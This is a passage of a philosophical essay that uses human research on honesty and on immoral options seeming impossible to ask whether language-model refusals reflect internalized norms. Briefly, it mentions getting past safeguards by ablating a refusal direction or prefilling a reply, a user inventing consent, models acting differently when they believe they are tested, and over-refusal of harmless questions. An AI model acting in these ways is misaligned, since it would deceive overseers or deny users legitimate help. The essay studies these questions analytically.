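Forbidden options would be easier to look for in tool use, because a harmful command begins with the name of a particular function, which is a much smaller target than a set of instructions. Researchers could look for that name as they might for "passport" in the identity theft example, but the prompt already contains it, so it would have to stand out from the names of the other available tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so it is unknown whether reasoning first would restore the lost refusals.

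## How people exclude or resist immoral options

People, like language models, can decline to do wrong without showing whether they considered it. A shopper who leaves a stranger's wallet on the counter may have wanted to take it, or may never have seen it as something to take. Some psychologists test which actions people treat as possible before they have time to reflect. Others give people a chance to cheat for money and look for signs of effort in those who stay honest. These researchers rely on quick answers, reaction times and brain scans because they can't ablate a concept in a person and rerun the same decision, as researchers can with a model.

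### Immoral acts that seem impossible at speed

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, asked whether people have a default sense of what is possible, which they use before they deliberate, and whether morality limits it. In the first of three studies, participants read short stories about someone with a problem and judged whether that person could solve it in various ways. One story, which Phillips (2017) describes, concerns a man called Josh whose car breaks down near a busy intersection on the way to the airport. The study covered 144 events of five kinds:

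| Kind of event | Example from Josh's story |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hailing a taxi |
| Improbable | Repairing the car by banging on it |
| Physically impossible | Teleporting to the airport |
| Immoral | Sneaking onto public transportation |
| Irrational | Giving up the car in return for a ride |

Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds. The others had unlimited time and reflected before answering. The researchers reasoned that people without time to deliberate would have to rely on their default sense of what is possible.

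In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), time to reflect made no real difference to how people judged ordinary events, which they considered possible either way. People who reflected rarely called immoral or irrational events impossible, while those who answered quickly did so almost 40% of the time. The difference was larger for immoral events than for irrational ones.

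People included fewer immoral options in their quick answers than in their answers after reflection. Late vetoing predicts the opposite, because people would first admit immoral options and then reject them. The exclusion was far from complete. People who answered quickly still judged immoral and irrational acts possible more than 60% of the time.

The second study tested whether the effect depends on the word "possible". Phillips and Cushman asked what the people in the stories "could", "might" or "may" do, and again compared quick answers with considered ones. Under time pressure, answers to all these questions moved closer to answers about what the person *ought* to do. Phillips and Cushman took this as a sign that the words all draw on one default representation with moral standards built in.

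The third study concerned judgements that depend on possibility without mentioning it, such as whether someone was forced to act. Suppose a bank clerk hands over money because a robber is threatening a customer. Whether the clerk was forced depends on what else the clerk could have done, and letting the customer die is physically possible but hardly seems an option. Phillips and Cushman compared people's judgements about force with both their quick and their considered judgements of possibility. Phillips reports that only the quick judgements, which reflect the default representation of what is possible, accounted for the judgements about force. This shows that excluding immoral options affects another judgement and is not just a slip caused by time pressure. The evidence covers only one kind of judgement, which the paper calls a case study.

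Young children also seem to exclude immoral options, even without time pressure. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later study that builds on this method, reviews experiments in which children aged three to five said that stealing was impossible and would require magic. They said this about as often for stealing as for violations of physical laws. Reflection may therefore be a skill that adults add to a default they have had since early childhood.

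Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the speeded test as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They then set the events in a war, where soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. A default that followed the rules of the situation should therefore treat the two kinds of killing differently. The war setting did not influence the effect as they had expected.

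### Why some options come to mind first

Phillips and Cushman think a default that leaves out wrongdoing makes sense for making decisions, even though it is a strange way to represent the facts, since people do steal and cheat. As Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017), ordinary people are not trying to be perfectly accurate about the world, and a practical person can ignore whatever isn't worth doing. Josh, for example, could try an unlimited number of things, but he has to call someone soon.

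Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) gave a general account of this in *How we know what not to think*, which reviews research from across the cognitive sciences. They concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to happen and generally valuable. They propose that the same bias appears in many tasks, including judgements about other people's actions, because its main function is to help people choose their own. The bias is useful because there are too many possible actions for anyone to list them all and then reject the bad ones.

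Other experiments suggest how likelihood and value combine. In one from *What Comes to Mind?*, participants learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing". The researchers varied how often people spent a given amount of time on it and how good it was to spend that long. The amounts that later came to mind roughly followed the product of the two:

chance that *x* comes to mind ∝ how common *x* is × how good *x* is

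As a made-up example, suppose that for Josh, hailing a taxi scores 0.6 for how common it is and 0.9 for how good it is, sneaking onto a bus scores 0.3 and 0.1, and banging on the car scores 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.54, 0.03 and 0.05. If these were his only options, he would think of the taxi 87% of the time and of sneaking onto the bus about 5% of the time, even though sneaking onto a bus is half as common as taking a taxi.

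On this account, immoral acts rarely come to mind because the rule that proposes options already gives them a low score, so no separate process has to recognize and stop them. This filtering is early but graded. The formula reduces an act's chance of being considered to zero only if the act has no value at all, and a very common wrong might still come to mind often. Applying the formula to immoral acts is an extrapolation, since the experiment was about amounts of time spent on a harmless hobby.

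The account also requires that people can score options before thinking about them. In a preprint reporting nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, Morris et al. found that people do this using stored estimates of value. An action that has worked well in the past comes to mind quickly, even when its past success is irrelevant to the present problem. People then plan carefully, but only among the few options that come to mind this way. They could therefore still reject a bad option while planning, so the same person might exclude most immoral options before considering them and reject a few afterward.

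Stored values might help explain the war result. If people carry a general estimate that killing is terrible, a story about a battlefield may not change that estimate within a second and a half, even for those who would decide after reflection that a soldier may shoot. It is just as possible that the participants did not know the rules of war well, or did not accept them.

Stored value can differ from moral value, though. A person who has often profited from cheating may have a high stored value for it, and cheating should then come to mind readily. The same mechanism that keeps immoral options from occurring to one person would make them occur to another, depending on what each has learned is rewarding.

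### Judging another person's options

A quick answer of "impossible" doesn't show that participants didn't consider doing the act themselves. They were judging what Josh could do, and they had nothing to gain from sneaking onto a bus. Philosophers who say that some acts are unthinkable for a good person are talking about that person's own choices.

Phillips and Cushman think the default applies to one's own choices. Phillips says in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) that people use the morally limited system to govern their own actions and to think about those close to them. They switch to another system when they need to expect wrongdoing, because people who never imagined that others might harm them would be badly prepared. The proposal is reasonable, but the three studies do not test it. They would support it more directly if participants had been slower to call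 an immoral act impossible for a stranger, or a known criminal, than for themselves.

The format also gives participants the option that the default is supposed to leave out. Someone who reads "sneak onto public transportation" has to represent that act to answer, much as a model told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge has to represent the bridge. So the study shows how people classify an immoral option that someone else has presented, but it doesn't test whether they would have thought of it themselves. Experiments in which people produce their own options come closer to testing that.

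Participants may also have understood the question differently under time pressure. People say "you can't do that" about both teleporting and stealing, so someone answering quickly may judge whether an action is acceptable rather than whether it is possible. The convergence between "could" and "ought" is as consistent with this reading as with a shared representation of possibility.

The later study of moral judgements found that the blurring also occurs in the other direction. It used 240 actions in 12 stories, and participants with 1.55 seconds to answer were more likely than others to say that improbable and irrational actions were not morally permissible. In one story, a mother discovers just before serving a birthday cake that it contains nuts, to which a child in the class is allergic. One of the improbable actions was finding a nut-free cake in the house, which people would not call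 wrong on reflection.

The researchers also had 584 people each answer one of five moral questions, such as whether an action would be acceptable or whether the person should do it. For each question, they calculated the share of people who said yes to each action, then how closely these shares correlated between questions. For immoral actions, the average correlation was 0.83 when people answered quickly and only 0.23 when they had time to think. "Acceptable" and "should" mean different things, and people with time to think distinguish between them. Under pressure, people seem to give one overall verdict on whether an action is a real option, whichever question they are answering.

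The researchers interpret these results as evidence that quick moral judgements reflect a default sense of what is possible. A more modest interpretation is that people under pressure just respond "no" to anything that strikes them as a bad idea. The judgements about force count somewhat against this second interpretation, because they suggest that the exclusion also affects how people answer a different question. On either interpretation, people respond negatively to an immoral option before working out the details, much as a model can register that a request is harmful without drafting an answer. Neither interpretation covers what people do when the immoral option would benefit them.

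### A chance to cheat

In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) gave people the chance to gain by lying and compared two hypotheses about why people stay honest in that situation. According to the "Will" hypothesis, honest people feel the temptation and resist it. According to the "Grace" hypothesis, they do not feel tempted. The first corresponds roughly to considering a forbidden action and vetoing it late, and the second to never having it as a live candidate.

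The participants lay in a scanner that uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. They tried to predict computerized coin flips, winning between $3 and $7 for a correct prediction and losing the same amount for a wrong one. Each trial belonged to one of two conditions:

- **No opportunity.** Participants pressed a button to record their prediction before the coin landed, so they could not lie about it.
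- **Opportunity.** Participants kept the prediction to themselves and pressed a button at random, which matched the physical movement in the other condition. After seeing the result, they reported whether they had been right, and the computer paid them according to the report.

The researchers wanted the obvious loophole to look accidental, so they told participants that the study tested whether people can foresee the future, and whether they do it better when their predictions are private and money is at stake. Each participant completed 70 trials of each kind. A further 70 trials, which the researchers didn't analyse, offered only a few cents, so that cheats could admit some losses at little cost and look more honest.

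The researchers could not tell whether any single report was a lie, but they could identify participants who reported improbably high accuracy. Of 35 participants, 14 reported being right at least 69% of the time, a score that honest guessing would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. The researchers classified these 14, who averaged 84%, as dishonest. They classified the 14 with the lowest scores, who averaged 52%, as honest, and the seven in between as ambiguous. The labels refer only to behaviour in this experiment.

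Since people guess right about half the time, an average of 84% implies that the dishonest group lied about roughly two-thirds of their losses. They reported the remaining losses truthfully even though they could have lied. Greene and Paxton call this "limited honesty".

In the critical trials, participants reported a loss when they could have lied. In the control trials, they also lost money but had no choice. If honest people resist temptation, they should respond more slowly in the critical trials than in the control trials, with more activity in brain regions associated with self-control. If they feel no temptation, there should be no difference. The table shows average reaction times in milliseconds.

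| Group | Reported loss, could have lied | Forced loss | Reported win, could have lied | Win recorded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 556 | 580 | 519 | 520 |
| Ambiguous | 585 | 548 | 511 | 507 |
| Dishonest | 800 | 611 | 527 | 504 |

The honest group took no longer to accept a loss they could have avoided than one they couldn't. They were 24 milliseconds faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. The dishonest group took 189 milliseconds longer when they told the truth about a loss than when they had no choice. They took hardly any longer to report wins, some of which were lies, than to register wins when they had recorded their predictions in advance.

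The scans showed the same contrast. When dishonest participants admitted a loss, activity rose in several regions that other studies link to conflict and self-control, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also rose when they reported wins. In the honest group, the same comparison for losses showed no additional activity anywhere in the brain. Greene and Paxton still found none when they used a much looser statistical threshold and looked only at the regions that had responded in the dishonest group.

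All 14 honest participants said afterwards that they had known they could cheat, so their honesty was not due to ignorance. The researchers excluded one person who had not noticed. The honest participants knew that lying would pay, yet the researchers found no sign that it competed with telling the truth. An option can apparently be available to someone without tempting them, just as information for a harmful answer can be readable in a model without that answer being a candidate for the model's output.

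Greene and Paxton conclude that their results favour the Grace hypothesis. In their survey, ordinary people tended to expect the opposite. One finding fits neither hypothesis. When honest participants accepted a win in the opportunity condition, activity rose in part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, and the researchers speculate that this might reflect pride or self-doubt.

### What the cheats were doing

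The extra activity in the dishonest group is harder to interpret. Greene and Paxton suggest that the participants may have been suppressing an automatic tendency to tell the truth, trying to resist the temptation to lie and often failing, or deciding each time whether to lie. The first explanation can't easily account for why activity was strongest when they told the truth. The researchers lean towards the third as the simplest, since activity rose both when these participants reported wins and when they admitted losses. On that interpretation, the extra activity shows that participants considered both options, but not that a separate process blocked one of them.

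National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* asks why honest choices by habitual cheats don't count as evidence for Will, since they seem to show people resisting a lie with effort. Greene and Paxton had already limited the Grace hypothesis to people who are consistently honest. The objection has some force, because this limit leaves room for Will in a good share of all honest acts. Some people in this sample told the truth easily and others with difficulty, so there is no single answer to whether honesty takes effort.

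The strength of the temptation may explain part of the difference. In *Response to Anticipated Reward in the Nucleus Accumbens Predicts Behavior*, Abe and Greene (2014) first used an unrelated task to measure how strongly participants' nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, responded when they expected money. This response predicted how honest the participants were when they then played the coin-flip game. Abe and Greene suggest that both hypotheses can be right, because people with a relatively weak response are honest without trying, while people with a stronger response may stay honest by resisting.

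*Do Patients With Parkinson's Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?* reports further evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. On a similar prediction task, the researchers classified about 3% of the patients as dishonest, compared with 20% of healthy participants. The patients' reported accuracy was unrelated to how well their frontal lobes worked, so better self-control does not seem to explain their honesty. The researchers could not test the effect of the patients' medication, which might account for some or all of the difference.

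If the reward explanation is correct, people can be honest without effort and without either filtering out the lie early or vetoing it late. A person may consider reporting a false win, weigh the $5 against lying, and decide not to lie because the money hardly matters to them. The coin-flip experiment can't distinguish an option that never comes to mind from one that comes to mind but has little appeal.

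### Control that works in both directions

Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, build on their earlier experiment to reconcile the hypotheses in another way. They argue that each person has a moral default, honest or dishonest, and needs self-control to depart from it, so a habitual cheat needs control to tell the truth and a habitually honest person needs it to cheat.

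Their evidence comes from individual decisions. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the earlier experiment, explains that the inferior frontal gyrus, which people need to inhibit responses, was more active when frequent cheats were honest and when generally honest people cheated. Speer and colleagues later concluded that the brain uses different mechanisms to override an honest default and a dishonest one.

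Activity in a control region may therefore mean that a cheat who admits a loss has held back a lie, as in late vetoing, or that an honest person who is about to lie has held back the truth. A researcher who doesn't know how the person usually behaves can't tell from the activity alone whether the person is resisting temptation or giving in to it.

Stress might weaken control and push people towards their defaults. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* reports that stress made cheats cheat much more and honest people cheat slightly less, as the account predicts. But the main analysis left out the most extreme 10% of participants, whose behaviour had little room to change. When the researchers included everyone, the interaction between stress and the default was still significant, although stress mainly affected the cheats.

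Tests that average over all participants give less consistent results, as one would expect if people's defaults differ. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), people could misreport private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. If lying takes effort, people with a longer string to remember should lie less, and they did in two of three experiments. A sample with many habitual cheats could give the opposite result, because remembering a longer string would make it harder for them to tell the truth.

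Speer and colleagues proposed the default partly to resolve this kind of conflict. But if researchers infer a person's default from how often that person cheats, they can describe any combination of behaviour and brain activity as either following or overriding it. Researchers can test the account by measuring the default on one occasion and using it to predict what happens on another, as Abe and Greene did with the response to reward. PsyPost's summary of a review by Speer and colleagues lists among the open questions whether the default is stable across a person's life and how much of it is innate.

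The wider debate is also unsettled. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* describes the Grace and Will theories as opposed and the data as conflicting. In experiments that support Grace, people were more honest under time pressure or with a distracting task. The speeded possibility studies seem consistent with this, since participants excluded immoral acts most when they had the least time. But those participants had nothing to gain, and cheating may be the quicker response for people who are used to it.

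### What absent activity leaves open

Greene and Paxton's case for Grace rests on a null result, and a study can miss an effect that exists. This null result is more informative than most because the same comparison found strong activity in a dishonest group of equal size. The honest participants therefore probably didn't exert as much control as the cheats did when admitting losses. But the study can't rule out a weaker effort, especially with 14 people whose reaction times varied widely.

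Greene and Paxton measured how active each region was, so their comparison could miss control that depends on how regions work together. *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance* examined these interactions while people made decisions about honesty. Among participants who valued honesty highly, parts of the prefrontal cortex were more tightly coupled with the inferior frontal cortex when telling the truth was expensive than when it was cheap. Stronger information flow between these regions was associated with less willingness to trade honesty for money. Such people may be using a control process even when no single region works harder. Alternatively, the coupling might be how the brain represents a firm value, with no temptation to overcome.

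Honesty that is easy in an obvious case may be harder in an unclear one. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024), people judged which side of a square's diagonal contained more red dots, and the wrong answer sometimes paid more. The researchers used behaviour in clear conflicts to classify people as honest or dishonest. In ambiguous conflicts, the honest people took significantly longer to respond and chose the profitable answer less often. The researchers interpret the delay as a greater need for control, but people who want to answer truthfully also have more reason to look carefully at the dots, which could explain it. Either way, honest answers took some effort in the ambiguous conflicts, whereas reporting the result of a coin flip leaves little to work out.

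The comparison may also have come too late to detect temptation. Greene and Paxton mixed opportunity trials with forced ones and compared them over the whole session. They acknowledge that honest participants may have felt tempted early on and deliberately put an end to it. Everyone did at least eight practice trials before the main task, and some participants pointed out then that they could cheat. The experimenter said he knew, explained that the design made this unavoidable, and encouraged them to follow the instructions.

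A participant could have thought about the money during the practice session and resolved then to report every loss. Reporting each loss would afterwards take no effort, and the scans would look the same as those of someone who had never been tempted. A late veto during practice would then have worked as an early filter in the scanner. Testing this would require scanning people from the moment they first notice they can cheat and tracking the activity trial by trial, because an average over 70 trials would hide an effort that lasted only one or two.

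## Whether a good agent should consider the forbidden option at all

Greene and Paxton's honest participants showed no sign of temptation when they could have lied for money. Several moral philosophers have argued that a norm is fully a person's own only when the person does not even treat violating it as an option. If they are right and the same holds for language models, evidence that a model filters out forbidden actions early is also evidence that it has internalized the norm against them. An agent has internalized a norm if it follows the norm for the reasons behind it, not just because something makes it comply.

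### Temperance, silence and moral vision

Aristotle drew the classic distinction in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, between temperance and continence, which is roughly self-control. Neither the temperate nor the continent person ever acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the continent person has bad desires. Suppose a temperate guest and a continent guest both decline a second glass of wine at dinner because they have to drive home. Only the continent guest wants the wine, but an observer would see no difference between them, just as with two models that both refuse.

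McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue differs from self-control because a virtuous person's reason to act well "silences" competing reasons instead of outweighing them. Courageous soldiers still value their lives and know that they are at risk, but when they have reason to stay, the risk gives them no reason to leave. If they instead counted the danger as a reason to run and decided that the reasons to stay outweighed it, they might also feel an inclination to run in proportion to the weight they gave it, and courage would then be no different from self-control.

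McDowell's view rests on the Socratic idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge, a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. If two people could see a situation in exactly the same way and only one of them acted well, that knowledge could not fully explain the good act. McDowell therefore denies that they see it in the same way. On his account, people who run, or who stay only with effort, have a desire to do otherwise that clouds their view of what the situation requires.

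In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams argues that the best way to rule out an action is often for it never to enter anyone's thoughts. People need to be able to rely on others not to kill or exploit them, and ethical life makes this possible partly by instilling dispositions that rule out certain actions from the start. He imagines a discussion about business rivals in which one man says that the group could of course have them killed, but should set that aside at once. The man is right to reject the option, yet nobody would feel easy with him. Williams calls the absence of such thoughts "deliberative silence".

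The philosopher Iris Murdoch placed the exclusion even earlier, in how people see the world between decisions. In her Yale Review essay *The Idea of Perfection*, she criticized philosophers who treat morality like a visit to a shop, where the customer surveys the goods and freely picks one. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote, and seeing clearly takes moral effort. In one of her examples, a woman regards her daughter-in-law as common and juvenile, and sees her as she really is only by attending to her with justice and love. People build up such ways of seeing all the time, so they have done most of their choosing before the moment of decision. Murdoch's ideal was to attend so well that no choices remained.

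These ideals all fit early filtering, but they differ in whether the agent can have the forbidden option in mind. A temperate or courageous person may think of it without feeling any pull towards it, much as Greene and Paxton's honest participants knew they could cheat. In Williams's ideal, the option doesn't come to mind at all. A refusing model that represented the forbidden answer would therefore fall short of Williams's ideal, but it would fall short of McDowell's only if it also treated that answer as a candidate response.

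### What such an agent might miss

An agent that cannot think of a wrong action cannot expect it from others or explain it to them. For example, a bank clerk who could not conceive of fraud would be easy to defraud and could not teach new staff about it.

Panizza (2020), in *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, describes vegans to whom eating meat does not occur when they choose their dinner. When they watch other people eat it, they see it as an option for others but cannot see it as one for themselves. This distinction gives defenders of filtering a partial reply, which is that good agents can think of a forbidden act, but not as something for them to do. A clerk, for example, could anticipate a customer's fraud without ever considering committing one. This would be hard to check in a model, because a feature for fraud might be active whether the model was anticipating fraud or considering committing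 it.

A filter can also exclude the right act, which is a harder problem for its defenders. Paul (2017), in *Good intentions and the road to hell*, discusses three philosophers who hold that people govern themselves partly by not reconsidering everything:

- Michael Bratman describes intentions as a "filter of admissibility" that keeps the number of options manageable.
- Richard Holton describes resolutions as a way of keeping tempting alternatives out of mind.
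- Harry Frankfurt argues that what people care about makes some acts unthinkable, mostly in the sense that they could not bring themselves to do them even if the idea came up.

Paul argues that all three accounts imply that some available options will never cross a person's mind. Her example is someone who has a policy of never taking the elevator and gradually stops thinking of it. That person might take the stairs even when somebody on the tenth floor needs help quickly. Paul concludes that people can do wrong without ill will or indifference, because their own settled commitments kept the right option from occurring to them. She thinks these accounts also imply that such people are to blame, and leaves open whether that implication is acceptable.

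The defenders of filtering partly concede the point. Murdoch warned that people readily build coherent but false pictures of the world. Williams gives virtually absolute priority only to the most serious obligations. He allows that someone can reasonably break an ordinary obligation when enough is at stake, and a person has to consider breaking it to conclude this. An agent therefore loses little by never considering killing a business rival, which almost nothing could justify, but much more by never considering telling a lie or breaking a promise.

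Others doubt that virtue rules out inner conflict. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that if doing right can involve a real loss, which a good person may justifiably feel, there is no principled reason that person could not also feel drawn to the alternative. An agent could then be virtuous even if it rejected a forbidden option only late in its deliberation.

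Another question is whether resisting a bad inclination deserves credit. Aristotle reports the common opinion that continence is good and praiseworthy, and he notes that continent people must have strong, bad appetites to overcome. Immanuel Kant, in what Williams describes as the purest form of his view, located the importance of morality in acting from the thought of obligation rather than from mere inclination. Williams agrees with Hegel's objection that this view makes it better for people not to be inclined to do right.

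The objection does not refute a more modest claim, that people who resist a strong temptation deserve credit even though nobody should wish the temptation on them. Resisting temptation is also clearer evidence that someone holds a norm than not being tempted is. Someone who turns down money she badly wants shows that she cares more about honesty than the money, while someone who turns it down without feeling tempted may be deeply honest or, as Abe and Greene's results on reward suggest, may not care much about money.

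### From timing to internalization

Applied to language models, the case for filtering suggests the following argument:

1. If an agent has internalized a norm, the norm shapes which options arise for that agent and does not just stop the agent from acting on them.
2. Interpretability can show which options arise in a model.
3. So interpretability can show that a model has internalized a norm.

Even if both premises are true, they can only show that a model has not internalized a norm. If every internalized norm keeps forbidden options from competing, then a model in which a forbidden option competes has not internalized the norm against it. But the absence of a competing forbidden option doesn't show that the model has internalized the norm, because something else may have kept the option out.

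The fact that an agent never considers a forbidden action does not by itself show that it has internalized a norm against it, because other things can also keep an action out of consideration. An agent that has never heard of phishing, for example, does not consider it. Bratman's filter would work for a burglar's plans as well as a nurse's, and Paul stresses that "the sinner and the saint" can govern themselves in the same way.

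The claim that internalized norms shape which options occur to someone is also doubtful. If "internalized" means virtue as Aristotle or McDowell understood it, the claim is true by definition, but then no one who has to make an effort to do right has internalized a norm. In ordinary use, a man who is often tempted to read his partner's messages, and never does because it would betray her trust, has internalized a norm even though the option still occurs to him.

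The claim is more plausible as a description of how a norm develops over time. Panizza allows that vegans may begin with an ordinary choice and only later stop seeing meat as an option. If they already held the norm when they made that choice, no longer seeing meat as an option shows how settled the norm has become, but it is a poor test of whether they hold it.

The claim about interpretability is only partly true. Researchers can trace the influence of a single concept such as "France", but they could easily miss a plan with many steps. The word "arise" also covers concepts that are merely present in the model, but a forbidden action counts against McDowell's kind of virtue only if the model considers it as something it might do.

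### A keyword filter and a late veto

Two hypothetical systems show why the order of events cannot settle the question. One searches each message for the words "steal", "stolen" and "fraud" and, if it finds one, returns a fixed refusal before the language model runs. The other is a model that always forms an answer, then considers whom the answer would affect, and blocks it if it would help to deceive someone for gain.

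| Request | Keyword filter | Late veto |
|---|---|---|
| "Write to my mother's bank as if you were her and change her address. She doesn't know." | Lets it through | Forms the letter, then refuses |
| "Write to my mother's bank to change her address. She asked me to, and she will sign it." | Lets it through | Writes the letter |
| "How can my mother tell whether someone has stolen her identity?" | Refuses | Answers |

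The keyword filter acts as early as possible in both layer depth and token time and never forms a forbidden answer, but it has no norms. McDowell contrasts a lioness defending her cubs, who is courageous only in a loose sense because she acts from blind instinct, with kind people, who act as they do because they recognize that the situation requires it. The keyword filter does not respond to anything that makes fraud wrong, so it stops the worried daughter and helps the dishonest one.

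Moving the filter inside the model would not help, because a direction in an early layer that responded only to those three words would make the same mistakes. Real models make finer distinctions, though some still refuse harmless questions because of an alarming verb.

The late veto depends on whether the mother consented, which is what makes one letter wrong and the other harmless. So the veto may rest on a norm against deceiving people, even though the model forms the forbidden letter every time. Aristotle would call this continence at best, not full virtue. But a man who drafts an angry message and deletes it after thinking about the person who will read it is also acting on a norm of his own.

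The veto may rest on a norm, but the model could instead be aiming to please whoever scores its replies. McDowell says an act does not count as kind if the person needed an outside incentive, such as a good reputation, to do it. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to vary the incentives as well as the facts, for example by changing whether the model has reason to believe it is being tested.

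### What timing leaves out

The two systems differ in how sensitive they are to reasons. A safeguard is sensitive to reasons if it responds to the facts that make an act wrong and ignores irrelevant ones. To test this in a model, researchers could write pairs of requests that differ only in a relevant fact, such as consent, and other pairs that differ only in wording. They could then check whether the internal state that prevents the answer changes with the relevant fact but not with the wording.

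McDowell's standard is more demanding, because he thinks that no virtue works alone. A kind person cares about other people's feelings, but also has to notice when one person's right matters more than another person's being upset. Likewise, a model that responds only to signs of danger would refuse a nurse who needs to know which dose of a drug is lethal so that she can avoid it. McDowell also doubts that anyone could write such sensitivity down as rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

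He supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes the correct series up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The earlier answers fitted the intended rule but did not show that the person was following it. Researchers who examine a model's internal states have better evidence, since they can see what the safeguard responds to as well as what the model writes. But they still test the safeguard on a finite number of requests, and it may respond differently to the next one.

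Another possible addition is the agent's own endorsement. In *Moral incapacity* (1993), Williams discusses people who "could not" do certain things, where the inability expresses their moral life. Someone may be unable to board a plane out of terror or unable to betray a friend, but only the second inability is moral. Williams distinguishes the two by their link to deliberation. As Panizza explains his view, a moral incapacity is one that the person endorses or would endorse on reflection.

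Williams's account of moral incapacity seems to leave out people who never deliberate about an act because it never occurs to them. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* replies that it is enough that they could deliberate, although the account needs an addition to cover the unthinkable. A filter that excludes an option before deliberation could then be the agent's own if the agent would endorse it on reflection. Researchers could test this by letting a model reason about an act it normally excludes and seeing whether it still rejects the act. If it kept concluding that the act was fine but still couldn't do it, the filter would be more like a phobia. The test is limited because a model's reasoning can misstate what drives its choices.

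An inability can also come from damage, as in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Those models could hardly write harmful answers, but that doesn't show whether they hold a norm against writing them.

Panizza asks how anyone can tell whether failing to see an option is insight or blindness. She answers that it can be insight when it results from learning more about what the act involves, and she cites a European survey in which people who knew more about animal farming were more likely to reject its products. That correlation is weak support, since people who already reject these products may be the ones who look for information. The question applies to models too. Reflection training, in which a model learned from its own statements about honesty, is closer to what Panizza has in mind than training that only penalizes forbidden words.

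### Whether an early filter is harder to remove

Developers might prefer early filtering because, if the filter fails, the model still has to compose the forbidden answer. That may help when the filter is disturbed only slightly or briefly, but a model that can write the answer will do so once the filter is gone. If the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues ablated belonged to an early filter, that filter was easy to remove.

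How hard a safeguard is to remove probably depends less on when it acts than on how much of the model's processing it involves and whether the harmful ability remains. A safeguard that acts early in the reply can even be weaker than one that acts later. For example, Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of chat models by writing the first words of the reply themselves.

People may also gradually stop ruling out forbidden options early. *The effects of thinking the unthinkable*, a Personalist Project blog post about teaching ethics, gives the opinion that students' moral commitments weaken when teachers ask them to consider the circumstances in which they might commit a serious wrong. Panizza cites a 1984 article by Peattie, who argued that calm planning for nuclear war had made something that should be beyond consideration seem normal. If this is right, an option can become thinkable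 simply because people keep discussing it, even if no one gives a good reason for it.

None of this determines whose norm it is. A filter may be only an external constraint on the agent even if nobody can remove it. A norm that is easy to remove may still be the agent's own until it is removed, just as a person who becomes deceitful after a brain injury may have been honest before. Nor does instilling a norm through training make it the developers' norm, since children can come to hold as their own the norms that parents and teachers instil in them.

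To judge how firmly an agent holds a norm, we should look at what makes it give the norm up. A man who gives up his honesty for a bribe did not hold it very firmly, but we wouldn't say that of a man who lost it through brain surgery. Ablating a direction in a model is closer to surgery, while offering it a reward is closer to a bribe. An agent that holds a norm because of the reasons behind it should sometimes make an exception when given a good reason, so such an exception need not mean that it held the norm weakly.

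That openness is also a weakness, since a user can invent the reason. The daughter in the example could falsely claim that her mother had agreed to the letter, and a model that responded to the facts as it understood them would write it. For the gravest harms, developers may therefore want a safeguard that no argument can override, even though it would be weaker evidence that the model holds the norm as its own.
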